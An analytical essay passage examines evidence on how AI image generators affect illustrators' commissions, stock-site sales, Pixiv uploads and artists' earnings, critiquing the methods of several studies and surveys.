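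In the regression, personal orders rose about nineteenfold relative to wallpapers, which is possible only if there were very few beforehand, probably under ten a week. *Personal artwork commissioning market* (2024), a student essay on the Chinese sites, suggests why there were so few. Individual buyers often don't know what they want until they see an example, so Mihuashi added "display windows" where artists list prices and sell slots. The leak study describes only orders that clients post. Some of the increase could therefore come from fans who switched from buying through windows to posting requests, which would raise the count without increasing the number of pictures sold.

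Commercial clients may also have been using AI tools while commercial orders on one site stayed stable. Cheung's *Is the panic over AI art overblown?* describes Zhang Wei, a Chinese illustrator with eight years' experience, whom a company hired one October to draw characters for novels. It wanted 65 sketches at 120 yuan each, so he expected 7,800 yuan. The company paid promptly for the first sketch, but days later it replaced him with an AI tool and showed him the results, which he thought were pretty good. If the company had posted the job on a site like Mihuashi, it would still have counted as an order.

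### What one comparison market can show

The average price can fall without any artist charging less. Suppose a site handles ten commercial orders at 2,000 yuan and ten personal ones at 200, an average of 1,100. If forty more personal orders come in at 200 yuan each, the average drops by 55 per cent, to 500, even though every client pays the old price. A similar shift towards personal orders must explain part of the fall on Mihuashi, where commercial prices fell only about 9 per cent relative to wallpapers.

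The average price of personal orders also fell, by about 63 per cent after conversion, so this isn't the whole explanation. But that average would fall too if more fans asked for quick sketches instead of polished paintings, and the data do not record how elaborate each picture was.

The paper marks every effect in its main table as statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, but these significance levels are not meaningful. The margin of error on the price effect is two trillionths of a yuan, which no set of weekly orders could support. The researchers calculated the uncertainty by comparing categories with each other, and with only one affected category and one comparison category, the formula returns zero apart from rounding.

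The main uncertainty is whether something else affected character drawings (tachie), but not wallpapers, between October 2022 and February 2023. That period includes the New Year holiday, when students have free time and gift money, and the data include no earlier autumn for comparison. A promotion or a redesigned order form on Mihuashi could have had the same effect. Comparing character drawings with five or six other categories would have shown whether they stood out from all of them.

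Artists who had registered before the leak received 97 per cent of the completed orders that followed it and 98 per cent of the revenue. The researchers infer from this that newcomers using generators had not pushed out the existing artists. That is a fair reading of those five months, although newcomers had little time to build a reputation. The existing artists would also include anyone who registered in September 2022 and generated every picture.

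The figure also describes existing artists as a group. If the number taking orders doubled because people with dormant accounts came back for the cheap work, average revenue per artist would fall by 12 per cent even with a 76 per cent rise in total revenue. The researchers do not report income per artist.

### What the change does to one artist

They also have no data on hours. Suppose an illustrator sells ten character portraits a month at £200 each. Each one takes eight hours to draw and two hours of emails, approval sketches and invoicing. Then her price halves and her orders double.

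| | Before | No time saved | Drawing time halved | Drawing time cut to two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits a month | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Price | £200 | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Monthly income | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Hours per portrait | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Hours a month | 100 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Income per hour | £20 | £10 | £16.67 | £25 |

Her clients spend the same total in every column, so her income doesn't change. If the software saves her no time, she works twice as long for the same money. She probably can't manage 200 hours, and if she stops at 120 she earns £1,200. Halving her drawing time per portrait is not enough to restore her hourly pay, because each client's emails take as long as before and she has twice as many clients. To earn more per hour, she has to cut the total time per portrait by a larger percentage than the price fell.

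The same test applies to Mihuashi, where prices fell by 47 per cent. Artists needed to finish a picture in about half the time to earn as much per hour, whatever happened to total revenue. Taking on more orders raises an artist's income only if she has hours to spare, as many freelancers do. An illustrator with no work three days a week could be very glad of 76 per cent more revenue, even at a lower hourly rate.

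### When buyers can make the picture themselves

The market expansion of 2022 may have depended on image generators being mediocre. A fan could generate a character with six fingers on one hand and pay an artist to fix it. Today's generators usually draw fingers correctly, and they let fans make corrections themselves.

Fiverr, a site that sells a lot of cheap design work among other services, has been losing buyers. Fiverr (2025) reported that its active buyers fell by 11.7 per cent in the year to September 2025, to 3.3 million. Over the following year they fell by another 25.8 per cent, to 2.4 million, according to Edgeman (2026), in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. The remaining buyers spent 12.9 per cent more each, about $373 a year. Together, these two changes imply that total spending fell by roughly 16 per cent. The company's quarterly income from its marketplace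 fell faster, by 24.7 per cent.

Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, explained the losses by writing that AI "absorbs high-volume, low-value, transactional tasks", according to Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026). He also says AI assistants have reduced the traffic search engines send to the site, so some of the missing buyers may never have found Fiverr. The figures cover every service Fiverr sells, from logos to programming.

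Sales of graphics and design projects worth $1,000 or more rose by around 15 per cent. But projects of that size, in every category, make up only 16 per cent of the value of completed work. Even if their sales had risen by 15 per cent in every category, that would have added about 2 per cent to the previous year's total.

Mihuashi's growth in 2022 was at the cheap end of the market, where Fiverr is now shrinking. Likely reasons for the difference include better tools and the type of buyer, since a café owner buying a $20 logo doesn't much care who made it.

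Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) reports a more encouraging figure, an 8 per cent rise in US job postings for creative professionals between September 2025 and April 2026. Adobe sells AI tools to those professionals, the figure covers all creative jobs, and seven months is too short to rule out an ordinary seasonal rise.

Private buyers of character art have been more loyal. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people from the Chinese anime-art community that uses Mihuashi, most of them both artists and buyers. These buyers know about image generators but still commission people to draw pictures for birthdays, avatars and characters they have invented. They value the artist's effort and see discussing the picture with the artist as part of the purchase. Mihuashi and its rival Huajia each say they have about 100,000 verified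 artists, according to Sixth Tone's *Keep Drawing Your 0.5-Yuan Masterpieces, Kid*. Neither source includes order counts, so it is still unknown whether the surge of late 2022 lasted.

American and European habits may not be so different. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), many artists who sell at conventions or take private commissions said their customers reject generated art. These artists hear from a biased sample, since customers who are happy with a generated picture no longer come to them.

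This loyalty makes it hard for artists to save time with generators. The leak study predicted that artists would use them to serve more clients at lower prices. But in December 2022, two months after the leak, the Japanese commission site Skeb banned illustrations made even partly with AI (Morrissy, 2022, *Japanese Art Commission Platform Skeb Bans AI Art*). The community that Shen and colleagues studied expects its artists to oppose AI publicly. Buyers who suspect an artist of secretly using it may challenge her to draw a new picture on a livestream while other members watch and vote.

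Both sides often stake money, commonly two or three times the price of a commission. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided against the artist. An artist in this market who uses a generator to work faster has to hide it and risk her reputation. An artist who draws without one saves no time, so any cut in her price lowers her hourly pay.

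## Crowding out of human artists on stock and art-sharing sites

Unlike artists who work on commission, artists who post their work on stock libraries or art-sharing sites finish a picture before they have a buyer, then hope that somebody downloads it or subscribes to see more. They have no orders to lose, but generated pictures can still draw away their buyers and viewers.

Crowding out occurs when human artists produce less, or leave a market, because generated pictures compete for the same buyers or viewers. Suppose customers of a stock site download an illustrator's drawing of a lighthouse 40 times a year. Other sellers then upload 500 generated lighthouses, and her downloads fall to 25 a year. She may decide that another lighthouse isn't worth drawing. Her downloads could fall even if buyers don't prefer the generated pictures, because her drawing may have slipped to the ninth page of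 search results.

### A stock site that let generated pictures in

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an unnamed stock site with almost half a billion pictures and videos. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept generated pictures if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site suspends sellers who hide their use of a generator and removes all their pictures.

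The site did not allow generated pictures in the section of its library for pictures that show real brands or illustrate the news, which gave the researchers a comparison group. They collected the results for 1,841 narrow search terms and treated each term as a small market. The terms included 395 brands, such as Starbucks, and the rest were ordinary subjects, such as "tennis ball". The sample covers 3.3 million pictures by 62,124 sellers.

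From the seventh month after the announcement, the researchers report, ordinary markets had 88 per cent more active sellers each month than they would have had if they had followed the brand markets. New pictures rose by 78 per cent and sales by 39 per cent, while the number of sellers uploading human-made pictures fell by 23 per cent. The figures for pictures and sales are changes in logarithms, as in the Mihuashi study, so they understate the rise. Goldberg and Lam convert the first one themselves later in the paper, to 119 per cent. The same conversion gives these results for the main estimates:

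| Change relative to brand markets | All pictures | Human-made pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers active in a month | +89% | −22% |
| New pictures in a month | +119% | −20% |
| Sales | +48% | −32% |

The two figures for new pictures imply that people made only about 37 per cent of new pictures after the site opened to generators. The paper reports a human share of 64 per cent, probably because that average includes the six months before the policy took effect.

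The 22 per cent drop is in the number of people who uploaded a human-made picture to a given market in a given month. Photographers who switched to a generator or took a few months off count towards the drop, so it does not mean that 22 per cent of human artists left the site.

The timing is also hard to explain by competition alone. Human-made uploads had already fallen by 14 per cent in the six months between the announcement and the opening, about 70 per cent of the eventual fall. Hardly any generated pictures were on sale yet, so they can't have taken many buyers. Artists may have stopped uploading because they disliked the policy or expected many generated pictures to arrive. Something else may also have reduced uploads of ordinary stock pictures, but not pictures of brands, in early 2023. For example, buyers may have begun to generate their own pictures of ordinary things such as tennis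 balls.

The rise in total sales is the least certain figure in the table. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold, but not when or how often, so they counted one sale per picture and dated it to the month of upload. When they spread the sales over later months, using the pattern in a sample they checked twice, the rise shrank from 48 per cent to 13 per cent. Matching ordinary markets with brand markets of similar size and sales gave a rise of 26 per cent. The estimated fall in sales of human-made pictures varied much less, from 32 to 38 per cent across the three methods.

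### Search and congestion

Total sales can rise while each seller does worse, and Goldberg and Lam use a model of costly search to explain how. Each possible buyer decides whether to visit the site, looks at one picture at random, and buys it if it suits. More people visit when pictures are more likely to suit them, and when the site offers more choice:

share of buyers who visit = average chance that a picture suits + β × size of the collection

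Here β measures how much buyers value a wide choice. Suppose a site has 1,000 possible buyers and 100 human-made pictures, each of which suits 30 per cent of visitors, and every 100 pictures on the site adds 10 percentage points to the share of buyers who visit. Then 40 per cent of buyers visit, and they buy 120 pictures. The table shows what happens when sellers add 100 generated pictures of varying quality.

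| Pictures on the site | Visitors | Total sales | Sales of human-made pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human-made | 400 | 120 | 120 |
| The same, plus 100 generated that suit 10% of visitors | 400 | 80 | 60 |
| The same, plus 100 generated that suit 30% | 500 | 150 | 75 |
| The same, plus 100 generated that suit 50% | 600 | 240 | 90 |

When the generated pictures are poor, the market shrinks because visitors waste their one look on something unusable. When they are as good as the human-made ones, total sales rise by a quarter, but the number of pictures doubles, so average sales per picture fall from 1.2 to 0.75, an effect economists call congestion. Human artists lose sales in every row with generated pictures. They would return to 120 sales only if the generated pictures suited 90 per cent of visitors, because the site would then attract twice as many people.

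On the real site, total sales rose while the share of new pictures that sold fell by 4.8 percentage points, from about 24 per cent in ordinary markets. This result is closest to the third row. Real buyers type several words, scroll through hundreds of thumbnails and can filter out generated pictures, rather than looking at one random picture. A filter that worked perfectly would protect human artists from congestion, so they would lose only the buyers who are happy with a generated picture.

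### What the buyers gained

The site charges the same price for every picture and pays the seller 33 per cent of it. On a $30 monthly subscription for ten pictures, the seller gets about $1 for each picture used.

An illustrator who values the time spent on a drawing at $40 needs forty such sales to break even, while someone who can make a picture for 10 cents needs only one sale for every ten uploads. Sellers here could not cut prices to win customers, as they can in most markets when their costs fall sharply, so the lower cost led to more uploads instead. Buyers got more choice at the same price. The study could not have detected a cheaper subscription, though, because a price cut would have applied to ordinary and brand markets alike.

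Subscribers may also have used more of an allowance they had already paid for. For example, a blogger with an allowance of ten pictures a month who used to find six suitable ones and now finds eight gets two more at no extra cost.

The measured gains in variety and quality are small. The researchers measured variety with software that turns each picture into a list of about a thousand numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. New pictures became about 3.5 per cent less similar to the older ones in their market, and the spread among them grew by about 6 per cent. The paper's introduction gives a rise in variety of 28 to 35 per cent, but this seems to be relative to the normal differences between markets rather than to the starting level.

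To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a program on pictures from before the policy to predict which ones would sell. Given one picture that sold and one that didn't, it scores the sold picture higher about 72 per cent of the time. The average predicted chance of a sale rose by less than half a percentage point, from about 49 per cent. The program measures how closely a new picture resembles those that used to sell. Because it was trained almost entirely on human-made pictures, it also had little chance to learn that buyers reject hands with six fingers.

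The study doesn't measure the time buyers spend searching. If a picture costs $3 and a designer costs her employer $40 an hour, five extra minutes of searching more than doubles the picture's real cost. An in-house designer quoted in PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites ‘Unusable’* (2025) said that generated pictures kept appearing on Adobe Stock even when she excluded them, and that she often noticed the unfinished edges only after downloading a picture and opening it to edit. One designer's account doesn't establish how common this is, but for some buyers the extra time could easily cancel out a 6 per cent gain in variety.

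The title of Waikar's (2025) Stanford account of the study, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win*, sums up the result. These "consumers" are the site's customers, mostly businesses, bloggers and journalists. The study has no data on whether people who read the blogs or buy the products are better off.

### Small subjects and pictures of people

Goldberg and Lam write that niche markets tipped almost completely to generated pictures, but their estimates show a smaller shift. They split the markets at the median size, 374 pictures before the policy, and the converted results are below.

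| | Smaller markets | Larger markets |
|---|---|---|
| All new pictures | +163% | +85% |
| Human-made new pictures | −13% | −25% |
| Sales of human-made pictures | −23% | −38% |
| Human-made share of new pictures, implied | 33% | 41% |

The share of generated images did rise more in smaller markets, but because more of them were added, not because more human artists left. This is probably because few artists had covered these subjects. If only a handful of buyers a year want a picture of a left-handed cellist, hiring a model and a cello isn't worthwhile, but generating the picture is easy. Human artists lost more in larger markets, where they already had many competitors.

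Human artists' uploads fell by 17 per cent in markets that mainly contain pictures of people and by 23 per cent elsewhere, even though total uploads grew faster in the markets with people. The site requires a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture. A photographer who has hired a model can supply one, but the requirement is awkward for a generated face that happens to resemble a real person. This may explain the difference, though the researchers didn't test it separately from other differences between the two kinds of market.

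Goldberg told Waikar that among artists, "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave." His evidence is that the predicted chance of selling a human-made picture rose by about a tenth of a percentage point. His view is harder to reconcile with the paper's finding that sales of human-made pictures became much more concentrated, from the equivalent of about seven equal sellers in each market to about five. Goldberg and Lam acknowledge that those who left included artists with a substantial share of sales.

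### Pixiv: fewer uploads

Illustrations on Pixiv are free to view, and artists earn money by turning viewers into paying subscribers, commission clients or buyers of printed books. Kim and colleagues therefore measured crowding out by counting uploads and bookmarks.

Their comparison group is comic artists, whose characters have to look the same in every panel. To show how poorly NovelAI's generator kept a character consistent, the researchers print two pictures it made from the same request, for an anime character in a business suit playing the guitar. The guitar straps and pickups differ, as do the colour and buttons of the shirt.

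After NovelAI's release in October 2022, uploads by illustrators fell by 10.1 per cent relative to those by comic artists, measured over six months. The study covers about 675,000 illustrators who were already on the site, only about one in 200 of whom switched mainly to generated pictures. The average illustrator posted one or two pictures a month, excluding any effect of the tools, so the fall amounts to roughly two pictures a year. Newcomers who used generators posted about 15 a month.

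Accounting for the generated comics on the site changes the estimate only modestly. If the damage to each group was proportional to its share of generated posts (22 per cent for illustration and 4 per cent for comics), the true fall for illustrators would be about 12 per cent rather than 10.

A bigger omission is artists who quit. Kim and colleagues follow each artist from the first post to the last one in their data, so an illustrator who posted for the last time in September 2022 drops out of the calculation instead of counting as zero posts afterwards. The 10.1 per cent therefore describes artists who kept posting at least occasionally, and the full loss of human-made pictures must be larger if more illustrators than comic artists quit.

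The most productive illustrators cut their uploads most. Uploads fell by about 15 per cent among the top 1 per cent, who had posted more than ten pictures a month, but rose by about 7 per cent among the less productive half. The researchers suggest that beginners may have used the tools for rough sketches or finishing touches, but can't observe such use. Studies of more prominent photographers and digital artists found falls of 21 to 38 per cent, but the researchers point out that such samples exaggerate the effect on artists as a whole.

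The reported fall in uploads is 14.3 per cent for illustrators who sell through links, meaning that more than half of their posts link to a commercial site such as Patreon, and 9.4 per cent for other illustrators. The regression doesn't quite show that people who draw for money were hit harder, because the 14.3 per cent compares commercial illustrators with comic artists who have commercial links, and those artists increased their uploads by about 12 per cent after October 2022, relative to other comic artists. Commercial illustrators' uploads held up about 6 per cent better than those of other illustrators.

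Whether 14.3 is the right figure depends on why the commercial comic artists were posting more. If the cause would have increased posting by all commercial artists, as the return of conventions after the pandemic might have, then commercial illustrators missed out on that growth and the comparison is fair. If it affected only comic artists, the figure is too large.

### The loss of viewers' attention

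Pixiv users can bookmark a post to save it to their collection. Bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by 28.5 to 32.4 per cent relative to comics, about three times the fall in uploads. Illustrators who sell subscriptions or books depend on this attention, so losing it may matter more to them than the drop in uploads, but Kim and colleagues have no data on earnings.

Bookmarks per human-made picture fell by 30 per cent, more than they would have if generated pictures had only taken a share of a fixed total. Among recent posts, generated illustrations by established artists received about 63 bookmarks a month and human-made ones about 75. At those rates, if a fifth of new illustrations were generated and the total number of bookmarks stayed the same, each human-made picture would lose a little under a fifth of its bookmarks.

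Some viewers may have grown tired of sifting through generated pictures and looked at fewer illustrations. Others may have turned to comics, which would distort the comparison badly because illustrations in the study collected about seven times as many bookmarks as comics. If 2 per cent of illustration bookmarks moved to comics, comics would gain about 14 per cent, and the method would show a fall of 14 per cent for illustrations. The direction of the result is believable, but the estimated size could be quite wrong.

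Comparing fan art of different series gives better evidence that generated pictures were responsible. Most posts on Pixiv are fan art of a particular game, comic or cartoon, and the number of generated pictures varied widely between them. The video game Genshin Impact had the most relative to its earlier human-made art, while the comic Jujutsu Kaisen had almost none. The researchers' estimates imply that a series with one generated picture for every two illustrations fans used to post would get about 45 per cent fewer bookmarks per post than a series with none.

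The corresponding difference in uploads is only about 7 per cent, and a link at least that strong would appear by chance roughly one time in thirteen if there were no real link. Generated pictures clearly reduced artists' audiences, but the evidence that they made artists draw less is weaker. Many people on Pixiv draw for pleasure and would carry on with a smaller audience. Others may have stopped posting for reasons other than competition. Kim and colleagues cite research, for example, which found that photographers upload less when a company uses their pictures to train AI.

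More recent evidence on attention is thin. Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026) reports a survey of more than 16,000 people who make things to publish, including videos. Among those who find it harder to stand out than a year ago, 53 per cent blame the volume of content and 42 per cent say AI-generated content makes it harder for distinctive work to break through, according to eWeek's *Adobe Says 87% of Creators See AI Driving Growth*. These figures reflect respondents' opinions, and Adobe sells generative AI tools.

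### How artists responded

Artists on the stock site mainly responded by uploading less or stopping. The combined spread of work by those who continued with human-made pictures narrowed by about 4 per cent. In the sample of markets that Goldberg and Lam plotted, new human-made pictures mostly filled gaps among the existing ones, while generated pictures clustered in areas that nobody had covered before.

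On Pixiv, artists seem to have moved away from their favourite subjects when those subjects attracted many generated pictures. Kim and colleagues looked at the tags that artists attach to posts, such as "black hair" or "school uniform", and picked out the 15 per cent of illustrators whose usual tags had attracted the most generated pictures. Before the release, the most crowded tags made up about a fifth of the tags these illustrators used. Afterwards, that share fell by around 2 percentage points.

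An illustrator can drop a tag such as "black hair" without changing the picture. This keeps her work out of crowded search results but also hides it from anyone searching for that tag. Part of the change may be regression to the mean rather than a response to the release. The researchers chose this group for what its members had posted before the release, and people selected for an unusually high figure tend to move back towards the average. The other 85 per cent of illustrators used the crowded tags slightly more afterwards, which regression to the mean would also produce.

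Illustrators who worked on the most affected series also spread their work across more series. The number each drew per month rose by 0.06 relative to less affected illustrators, equivalent to one in seventeen adding a series. An artist who drew only Pokémon might add Naruto so that she would lose only part of her audience if generated pictures flooded one of them. A hit new cartoon could also cause such a rise, and this comparison has no comic artists to help rule that out. An artist needs time to learn a new series' characters, and its fans don't yet know her.

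Neither study can track artists who move to other sites or jobs. The stock-site study counts people who switched to generators as losses, while the Pixiv study leaves out people who quit.

### Generated pictures on stock sites in 2026

The data in both studies stop by early 2024, and the number of generated images on the sites has grown since. According to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), Robert Kneschke, who writes the blog Daily Life of a Photo Producer, found 8.5 million generated pictures on Adobe Stock in May 2023, or 2.5 per cent of the total. By April 2025 he counted 313 million and 342 million others, so 48 per cent were generated. Adobe disputes the percentage.

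Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of AI-generated pictures on stock sites for 2026. Vecteezy, which runs a stock site, puts their share at about 50 per cent on sites that accept them. That is probably an older Adobe Stock figure rounded up. In *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a thread on Adobe's forum, a volunteer put the share at about 48 per cent in October 2025 and said that filtering out the generated pictures still left more than 434 million files.

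Together, these figures imply that in six months Adobe Stock gained over 90 million pictures not labelled as generated, which is odd because the first 342 million took some twenty years to collect. The two people may have counted different kinds of file, or many generated pictures may carry no label, as a user in the same thread complained in April 2026. Another user wrote that sellers were using software to trace generated pictures into editable drawings, which were badly built. If many generated pictures are unlabelled, their true share is above half, and the filter that should protect human artists misses them.

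The sites' own staff have also become overloaded. Kneschke wrote that the wait for Adobe Stock to publish a new picture grew from a few days to more than two months in some cases. Many photographers reported mass rejections for the first time, usually because their work was too similar to existing pictures. In May 2025, Adobe introduced weekly limits on submissions (Adobe, 2025). The limits vary by seller and, according to Kneschke, depend partly on past sales and acceptance rates. Human newcomers, who have no such record, complained on the forum that the limits slowed them down the most. Pixiv restricted mass uploads of generated work in 2023.

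Buyers have meanwhile found other sources, contrary to Goldberg and Lam's view that stock-site customers were unlikely to generate their own pictures because they pay mainly for clear rights and a reputable source. On an investor call in 2026, Adobe's David Wadhwani said its traditional stock business "saw a steeper decline than we expected" (quoted by the forum user Pieter12). Sabbadini (2026) reports in *Getty Images en faillite* that Getty Images, one of the largest picture libraries, went before a bankruptcy judge in October. Falling demand on that scale hurts every seller on these sites, including those who use generators.

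Some sites now advertise that they have no AI-generated pictures. iStock, which Getty owns, promises that people made every picture in its library. It also encourages customers to alter those pictures with AI, as Juniper found when the site invited her to try it (*“Always AI-free” says iStock*, 2026).

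## Losses artists report and what national data show

In autumn 2026, 46 per cent of the illustrators who answered a British survey said they had lost work because a client used generative AI. But a study of American government data up to 2024 found that earnings in the artistic occupations most exposed to AI had kept up with those in other artistic occupations. Both results can be right, because an illustrator can lose a commission without earning less over the year, and because the two sources cover different people.

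### The Association of Illustrators survey

The Association of Illustrators represents British illustrators, 549 of whom answered its 2026 survey. The Bookseller first reported the results in *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*. Most of the figures below come from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a summary of that report in the Beijing newspaper 新京报.

The share of respondents who had lost work because a client used generative AI rose from 32 per cent in 2025 to 46 per cent in 2026. More than half of the respondents said their income from illustration had fallen in the past twelve months, and 22 per cent of those had lost over half of it. Clients had sent 62 per cent of respondents generated pictures in a brief or a mood board (reference pictures showing the look a client wants). About 31 per cent had come under pressure to accept lower fees, and 27 per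 cent to deliver faster.

Clients had also asked 36 per cent to copy, alter or redraw a generated picture. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, describes them as hired to do this, which would not be true of an illustrator who was asked but refused.

The losses were large for a badly paid trade. Among respondents who knew they had lost work and could put a figure on it, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in a year, 40 per cent at least £5,000 and nearly a quarter at least £10,000. An illustrator who earned £12,500, the median in the Glasgow survey, after losing £5,000 of commissions would have lost almost 30 per cent of what she could have earned.

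A random sample of 549 would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain a rise of 14 points. But the question was whether people had ever lost work, so the share within a fixed group could only rise, even if losses were slowing. If the same people had answered both times, about one in five of those who hadn't lost work by 2025 would have lost some in the following year.

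The two figures probably come from different groups of people. The association's report also draws on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people, which may be the source of the 32 per cent. If so, the much smaller group who answered in 2026 may have been more worried to begin with.

Illustrators who saw themselves as part of a marginalised group were also more likely to have lost work, at 60 per cent compared with 36 per cent of the rest. For the overall rate to be 46 per cent, about 42 per cent of respondents must have been in the first group. If the true share among British illustrators were 25 per cent, the overall rate would drop to 42 per cent, so any over-representation of this group matters little.

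### Who answers a survey about AI

The bigger concern is that respondents chose whether to answer. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the questionnaire's opening page, lists reduced fees, shorter deadlines and style imitation as effects that illustrators are already seeing. The association says the answers will support campaigning and conversations with government, and it asks readers to pass the link to illustrators, agents, educators and graduates. It also invites people whom AI has not affected, but they have less reason to spend ten minutes answering.

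Suppose 10,000 illustrators see the survey link, and 20 per cent of them have lost work to a generator. If 10 per cent of those who lost work answer, but only 3 per cent of the others do, the association gets 200 answers from people who lost work and 240 from people who didn't. It would then report that 45 per cent had lost work, more than double the true figure.

Bias can also run the other way. Illustrators who ran out of work and took another job have probably stopped reading their association's emails.

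A survey of British photographers is a rare case in which the response rate is known. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that about 600 of the Association of Photographers' estimated 3,000 members responded, and that 58 per cent of them, or roughly 350 people, had lost work to generative AI. The share among all members could therefore range from 12 per cent, if no other member had lost work, to 92 per cent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

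### What other surveys add

The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers and illustrators, put the share of illustrators who had lost work at 26 per cent in 2024. The reported share rose to 32 per cent in 2025 and 46 per cent in 2026, but the figures come from two organisations that surveyed different people. An increase is still plausible because the tools improved a great deal over those years.

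The Freelance League of Japan received nearly 25,000 answers to its survey on generative AI, and only about 12 per cent of respondents reported losing income. Lost income is a stricter measure than lost work, because an illustrator who loses one commission may replace it with another. The League had about 45 times as many respondents as the British association, but a larger sample does not correct the bias that arises if worried artists are more likely to answer.

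*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* screened its respondents more carefully, asking people recruited through social media for a portfolio or other proof that they were professionals. Artists still chose whether to take part, and the researchers warn that people with strong negative views may be over-represented.

| Survey | Dates | Answers | Recruitment | Result |
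|---|---|---|---|---|
| British illustrators | 2026 | 549 | Open link, passed between networks | 46% had lost work |
| British photographers | Published January 2026 | About 600 | Members of one association | 58% had lost work |
| Visual artists, two-thirds of them in the US and Canada | October 2025 to January 2026 | 378 | Social media, with proof of profession; a convention; personal contacts | 54% said AI had reduced their income |
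| Bangladeshi freelancers | May to August 2025 | 30 | Personal networks, referrals, Facebook groups | 16 said AI was replacing freelance work |

In the survey of visual artists, 90 per cent said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 61 per cent reported disruption to their job or business. But 54 per cent said their income had fallen, while 43 per cent were neutral. Many artists therefore see the market getting worse but have not yet lost money.

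About 99 per cent of these artists disliked generative AI. In April 2026, Adobe, which sells such tools, surveyed 403 American creative professionals without telling them who was asking, and about 86 per cent were positive about AI on balance. The gap is too wide to be explained by Adobe's inclusion of photographers and video editors. At least one of the two samples, and probably both, is unrepresentative. Even so, 46 per cent of Adobe's American respondents were likely to call AI a threat to their profession, as were 51 per cent of its British respondents.

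Opinions about the market can also be mistaken for reports of personal loss. Of the 16 freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* who said AI was replacing work, 11 said it affected beginners, basic tasks or other kinds of work rather than their own. Only three of the 30 freelancers interviewed described pressure on prices directly. The interviews are more useful for explaining how losses happen. Lamia Siddiqua, a graphic designer, said many clients now get an idea from AI and send it to her as the brief, which she has to redo. Nearly two-thirds of the British illustrators had received generated pictures in the same way.

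### Makridis: artists' earnings in official data

Government surveys avoid most of the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, because statisticians choose whom to survey. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis 2025), since published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, combines two American sources. One is a survey of employers on employment and pay by occupation. The other is the American Community Survey, which samples households and so also covers self-employed artists.

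Makridis gave each artistic occupation an exposure score, an estimate of the share of its tasks that a language model could do or help with. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* lists scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, about 0.50 for art directors, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. The study uses difference-in-differences to compare pay, jobs and hours in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, with data from 2017 to 2024.

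Earnings in the exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others. Most estimates of the difference were close to zero or slightly positive, and could be due to chance. In some versions of the analysis, employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations in 2023. In the household data, earnings in exposed occupations rose modestly in 2023, and part of that gain faded in 2024. Hours worked rose more clearly from 2022 and stayed higher.

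This is fair evidence against a collapse, but much weaker evidence against a loss of, say, 5 per cent. Makridis told W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) that "the standard errors were high" for the link between AI use and higher earnings, and said the findings covered only the early days of the technology.

Like those in Siddiq and Zhang's Upwork study, these scores do not measure what image generators can do, and they rank a composer well above an animator. A magazine spot illustrator may have few tasks that a chatbot could do but many that an image generator could. If the score puts such illustrators in the group that is supposed to be unaffected, their losses lower that group's results.

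Occupation codes also make losses harder to detect in national data. The standard American classification groups illustrators with painters and sculptors, and has no separate category for concept artists. A fall in the price of packaging illustration could be hidden in an average that includes people who sell oil paintings through galleries.

The 2023 Hollywood actors' strike may also have distorted the comparison. American actors, whose occupation scores low for exposure, were on strike for about four months. If their earnings fell that year, exposed occupations would look better by comparison, and that advantage would fade in 2024, roughly as the household data show. But the strike also left directors and effects artists idle, and their occupations score much higher, so the net distortion could go either way.

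In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Makridis suggests that the increase in hours may come from more rounds of revision and more coordination, without any increase in earnings. Artists' hourly pay would then fall, but annual earnings data would show no change.

Artists who leave the profession no longer count towards its average earnings. If eight artists earn $40,000 a year and two earn $10,000, the average is $34,000. If the two low earners become teaching assistants, the average rises to $40,000, though none of the remaining artists earns more. Makridis's employment estimates should pick up such departures, and those are the estimates that point, uncertainly, towards a loss.

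### The 200,000 lost creative jobs

Other official figures look far worse. On 27 September 2026, Politano (2026) calculated in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the latest year. Two days later, Wilkins (2026) covered the story for the news site Futurism under the title *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, although Politano had written that it is extremely difficult to prove how many jobs AI has cost the arts.

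Film, television and sound recording lost more than 100,000 of these jobs, and publishing lost more than 70,000. The remaining industries, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design, lost around 30,000 combined. The counts are by industry, so they include a film studio's electricians and a newspaper's accountants. They leave out illustrators at toy companies, as well as freelancers, who are not on any payroll.

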